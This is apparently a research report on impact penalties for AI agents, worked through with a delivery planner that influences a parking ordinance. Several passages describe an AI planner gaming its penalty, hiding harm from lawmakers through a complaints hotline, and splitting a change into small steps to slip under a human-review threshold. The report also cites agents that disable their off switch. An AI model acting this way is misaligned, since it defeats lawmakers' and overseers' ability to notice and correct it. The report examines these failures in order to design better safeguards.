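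A city might reward the planner for reducing collisions at a junction. Without the planner, collisions would have continued and the council would have lowered the speed limit. The planner prevents the collisions, so the council leaves the limit alone, and the planner loses points because the law differs from what it would have been. After collecting its reward, the planner could reduce the penalty by lobbying for the lower limit or by letting collisions return.

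A planner can also use offsetting to exploit a crude measure of legal change. If the designers compare only the total hours when vans may stop, a planner that has caused the council to open one street for an hour could campaign to close another for an hour. The measured change would be zero, even though the council had rewritten two rules and different residents now had to live with the vans.

Turner and colleagues use a stepwise baseline, which resets at each decision, to avoid offsetting. The agent is penalized once for each change and has no reason to reverse it later. In their vase test, agents with this baseline left the vase safe, while those with a baseline running from the start put it back on the belt.

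But a stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects, as with the vase dropped from a tall building, and the law usually changes slowly. Researchers reduce this problem by simulating what would happen for some time with and without each action. Turner and colleagues' planning agents looked nine steps ahead. The delivery planner would have to look ahead to the council's vote, which might be a year away.

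Even then, a planner might have no reason to repair damage it had already done, just as the agent had no reason to close the door once it had left the house. A baseline that runs from the start would reward the repair, but it would also reward undoing improvements. With any of these baselines, distinguishing good offsetting from bad requires some judgment about which legal changes people want.

### Keeping lawmakers in the dark

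Even with a better baseline, the planner can still hide the harm it causes. Suppose it parks the vans in the side streets at dawn and gives residents a company hotline, so that they complain there instead of to the council. The hotline lowers the planner's score by 1 point but cuts the chance of an amendment from 0.30 to 0.05.

| Plan | Discounted score | Penalty | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
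| Dawn parking | 90.2 | 2.8 | 87.4 |
| Dawn parking with a hotline | 89.2 | 0.3 | 88.9 |
| Dispatcher's routes | 88.2 | 0 | 88.2 |

The penalised planner chooses dawn parking with the hotline. The same vans still park outside residents' homes, but the council is less likely to hear about them. Without the penalty, the planner wouldn't have paid for the hotline, so the penalty gives it a reason to hide harm.

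A legislature that responds to harm is partly correcting the people and machines that caused it, so the planner's hotline resembles an agent's attempt to avoid correction. Turner and colleagues found that agents disabled their off switch when the penalty counted only losses of ability. Counting gains as well stopped this in their test, because staying switched on changed what the agent could do. It wouldn't solve the hotline problem, because the planner avoids the penalty by keeping the law close to its baseline.

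The designers could estimate each plan's effect on the law as if the council knew everything the planner had done. The hotline would then leave the chance of an amendment at 0.30, and dawn parking with a hotline would score 86.4, less than the dispatcher's routes. No source found for this report tests this method, and it requires simulating another hypothetical world. But it would make the planner's score depend on the harm that lawmakers would react to, instead of how much they find out.

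A penalty on each agent's own effect also misses what many agents do together. With a penalty weight of 10, each of the thousand trading AIs would lose less than 0.004 points, even though together they would raise the chance of a ban by 63 percentage points. The designers would have to compare the whole fleet with its default and divide the penalty among the AIs.

### Influence that people want

Suppose the planner's cameras show that vans in one loading bay hide cyclists from other drivers. The planner can avoid the bay and publish this finding. This plan earns 99 points from deliveries and has a 0.50 chance of leading the council to amend the ordinance. Its discounted score is 89.2, 1 point higher than the score for the dispatcher's routes. If the company had already ruled out dawn parking, a planner without a penalty would publish the finding.

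With a penalty weight of 10, the plan loses 4.8 points for its effect on the law and scores 84.4. The planner therefore returns to the dispatcher's routes, which score 88.2, and the council doesn't learn about the danger from the planner.

A smaller weight wouldn't solve this. The planner stops publishing once the weight exceeds $1/0.48$, or about 2.08, but it still prefers to park at dawn until the weight exceeds 7.14. In this example, no single weight stops dawn parking and still lets the planner publish. The penalty depends on how likely the council is to act, and good evidence of danger may persuade a council more than angry letters do.

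The designers could reward the planner for publishing safety findings. Krakovna and colleagues rely on a similar balance in their example of an agent that makes an omelette. The reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the benefit of a slightly faster route doesn't outweigh the penalty for breaking a vase. Here, a bonus of more than 3.8 points would make publication worthwhile. But the designers would have to anticipate every kind of useful influence, and a large bonus might encourage the planner to publish trivial findings.

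The designers could also penalise only changes that loosen the law. The planner would then face no penalty if its finding led to a stricter rule, but it would also face none if dawn parking did. The designers would also be deciding, in place of the council, that stricter law is always better.

### Measuring how much the law has changed

So far the penalty has depended only on whether the council amends the ordinance, so correcting a spelling incurs the same penalty as a repeal. Krakovna and colleagues criticise a reward for reversibility on similar grounds, because it treats breaking an egg and setting the kitchen on fire as equally bad. An agent that has to break an egg anyway has no further reason to protect the kitchen. Likewise, if the planner's task required an amendment to add one loading bay, that amendment would incur the full penalty, and the planner could provoke others without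 increasing it.

The designers therefore need a measure of size. They could count amended words, check how many sample cases would come out differently, or count the people affected. With hypothetical figures, these measures might rate four changes as follows:

| Change | Words amended | Sample cases decided differently, out of 1,000 | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council renumbers the ordinance | 300 | 0 | 0 |
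| The council ends the morning ban at nine instead of ten | 1 | 12 | 20,000 |
| The council abolishes a parking exemption for disabled drivers | 40 | 12 | 150 |
| Wardens stop patrolling one street | 0 | 0 | 600 |

Counting changed words is easy to automate but gives the largest penalty to the change that matters least. It also misses changes in how courts interpret the law, which can happen without any change to a statute's wording.

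Sample cases are more informative. The designers could write a fixed set of situations, such as a van stopping outside a bakery at half past nine, and ask what each version of the law permits. If $o_i(L)$ is 1 when law $L$ permits the conduct in case $i$ and 0 when it doesn't, the distance between two versions is

$$d(L,L')=\sum_i v_i\,\lvert o_i(L)-o_i(L')\rvert ,$$

where $v_i$ is the importance of the case. This has the same general form as relative reachability and attainable utility, which both add up weighted differences between the actual world and a baseline. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning such weights from human feedback.

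This measure could cover new court rulings, but it misses the wardens' decision unless the designers also ask whether anyone would enforce the rule. The measure also depends on which cases the designers include. If the set of cases is fixed, a planner that optimises against it might favour plans that affect how the law treats other cases, so the designers would need to keep some cases secret or replace them regularly.

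Choosing the cases by taking a small random sample of people's aims would probably miss a parking rule that may matter a great deal to one baker and very little to anyone else's plans. Random selection worked in Turner and colleagues' crate test, where five random auxiliary functions were enough to prevent the side effect, because a crate in a corner gets in the way of many different goals.

Counting the people affected would include the street without wardens, but it would make the disabled drivers' loss look minor. The designers could give more weight to severe effects on a few people, but they would then have to judge whose interests matter most. Legislatures exist partly to make such judgments. A company that built its own judgments into its planner would again be deciding which legal changes are acceptable.

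### A test on people's preferences

The nearest tested case concerns recommender systems that change what their users like. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) compares simulated recommenders with and without a penalty for such changes. It rates their recommendations by the preferences users had at the time, by their original preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed if the recommender had picked items at random. For recommenders trained with full knowledge of how the simulated users behave, the scores were:

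| Preferences used to judge the recommendations | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| At the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The recommender without a penalty scored well on preferences it had helped to create and badly on the others. The penalty reduced its score on current preferences by about 30 per cent but greatly improved its scores on both baselines. Recommenders trained in an estimated simulation of the users showed a similar pattern, though the penalty reduced their score on current preferences by less, from 6.40 to 5.48.

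The experiment also tested whether using estimated preferences led to the right ranking. Judged by users' original preferences, the unpenalised recommender had an estimated score of 1.28 but a true score of −0.08, so the estimate missed some of the harm. The penalised recommender's estimated score was still much higher, at 5.57. Designers who estimated legal change might likewise rank plans correctly even if they got its size wrong, but they would also need the size to set the penalty's weight.

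This is encouraging evidence that a penalty can reduce a side effect without sacrificing too much. But users' preferences aren't a law that other people are trying to reform, so the scores can't show whether a penalised AI would block reforms or hide complaints from lawmakers.

### Human review

As an alternative to a penalty, the planner could ask a person to review any plan that would raise the chance of an amendment by more than 0.05. Dawn parking, lobbying and publishing the safety finding would all go to the reviewer, who could approve publication and reject the other two, which no single penalty weight could do in the earlier example.

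The review would still depend on the planner's forecasts, but these forecasts could be much rougher because the designers wouldn't have to convert legal change into points. Krakovna and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues in which an agent may change some features of its environment freely and asks a supervisor about others. They think it is unclear how well agents can learn a general rule for avoiding side effects from human oversight, and suggest that a penalty could reduce how much oversight people have to provide.

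Review could fail if the planner benefited from avoiding it. Dawn parking adds 28 percentage points to the chance of an amendment, so the planner could introduce it in seven stages of 4 points each, all below the threshold for review. The designers would need to add up the effects of related decisions, including those made by other copies of the planner. They would also have to choose the reviewer carefully. A manager at the delivery company might approve dawn parking because it could lead to a looser ordinance, and the company's interest in changing the law would then influence the decision again.

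### Voiding what an AI helped to make

*Law-Following AI* lists nullification rules among the ways to encourage the use of law-following agents. Such a rule could void official acts traceable to an AI agent that didn't comply with the law. It would fit Kolt's example of an agent that drafts lenient cryptocurrency regulations. If a court could strike down regulations drafted by a non-compliant agent, the agent would have less to gain from writing them.

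The rule would do little about incidental legal change. The delivery planner complies with the law, and elected councillors vote on the new ordinance. Voiding their decision because lawful parking had prompted it would deprive residents of an ordinance they had asked for. It could also let companies block reform. If any AI involvement made an ordinance void, a company could have its planner campaign for an amendment the company disliked, then challenge the result in court.

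The influence would also be hard to trace. A court can more easily find out which system drafted a regulation than decide whether a council would have acted without two hundred vans at dawn. Nullification therefore suits cases where an agent writes or makes an official decision itself.

### Developers' written rules

AI companies also give their models written guidance. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to take special care not to damage the mechanisms that support good governance and decision-making. In the December 2025 version of its Model Spec, a guide to how its models should behave, OpenAI says it won't allow people to use the models to erode participation in civic processes. These provisions protect the process by which people make decisions, whereas an impact penalty protects the content of the law from change.

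Neither company's guidance amounts to a full law-following design. Kolt notes that obeying the law isn't among the "hard constraints" in Claude's constitution, the prohibitions the model should never break. He suggests that governments could require such documents to include more explicit instructions to obey the law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that every AI model's constitution could in principle have to begin with a "special section that takes precedence", and Kolt proposes that law could fill that section.

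Written rules depend on how a model interprets them, and they lack the guarantees of a proof about incentives. They wouldn't necessarily close the gap, because a planner could reasonably conclude that dawn parking doesn't damage the council's ability to govern. But they could distinguish some cases that the penalty treats wrongly. The penalty could discourage publishing the safety finding, which may change the ordinance but gives councillors better information. It could also favour diverting complaints to a company hotline, which helps keep the ordinance unchanged by making it harder for residents to reach the people they elected.
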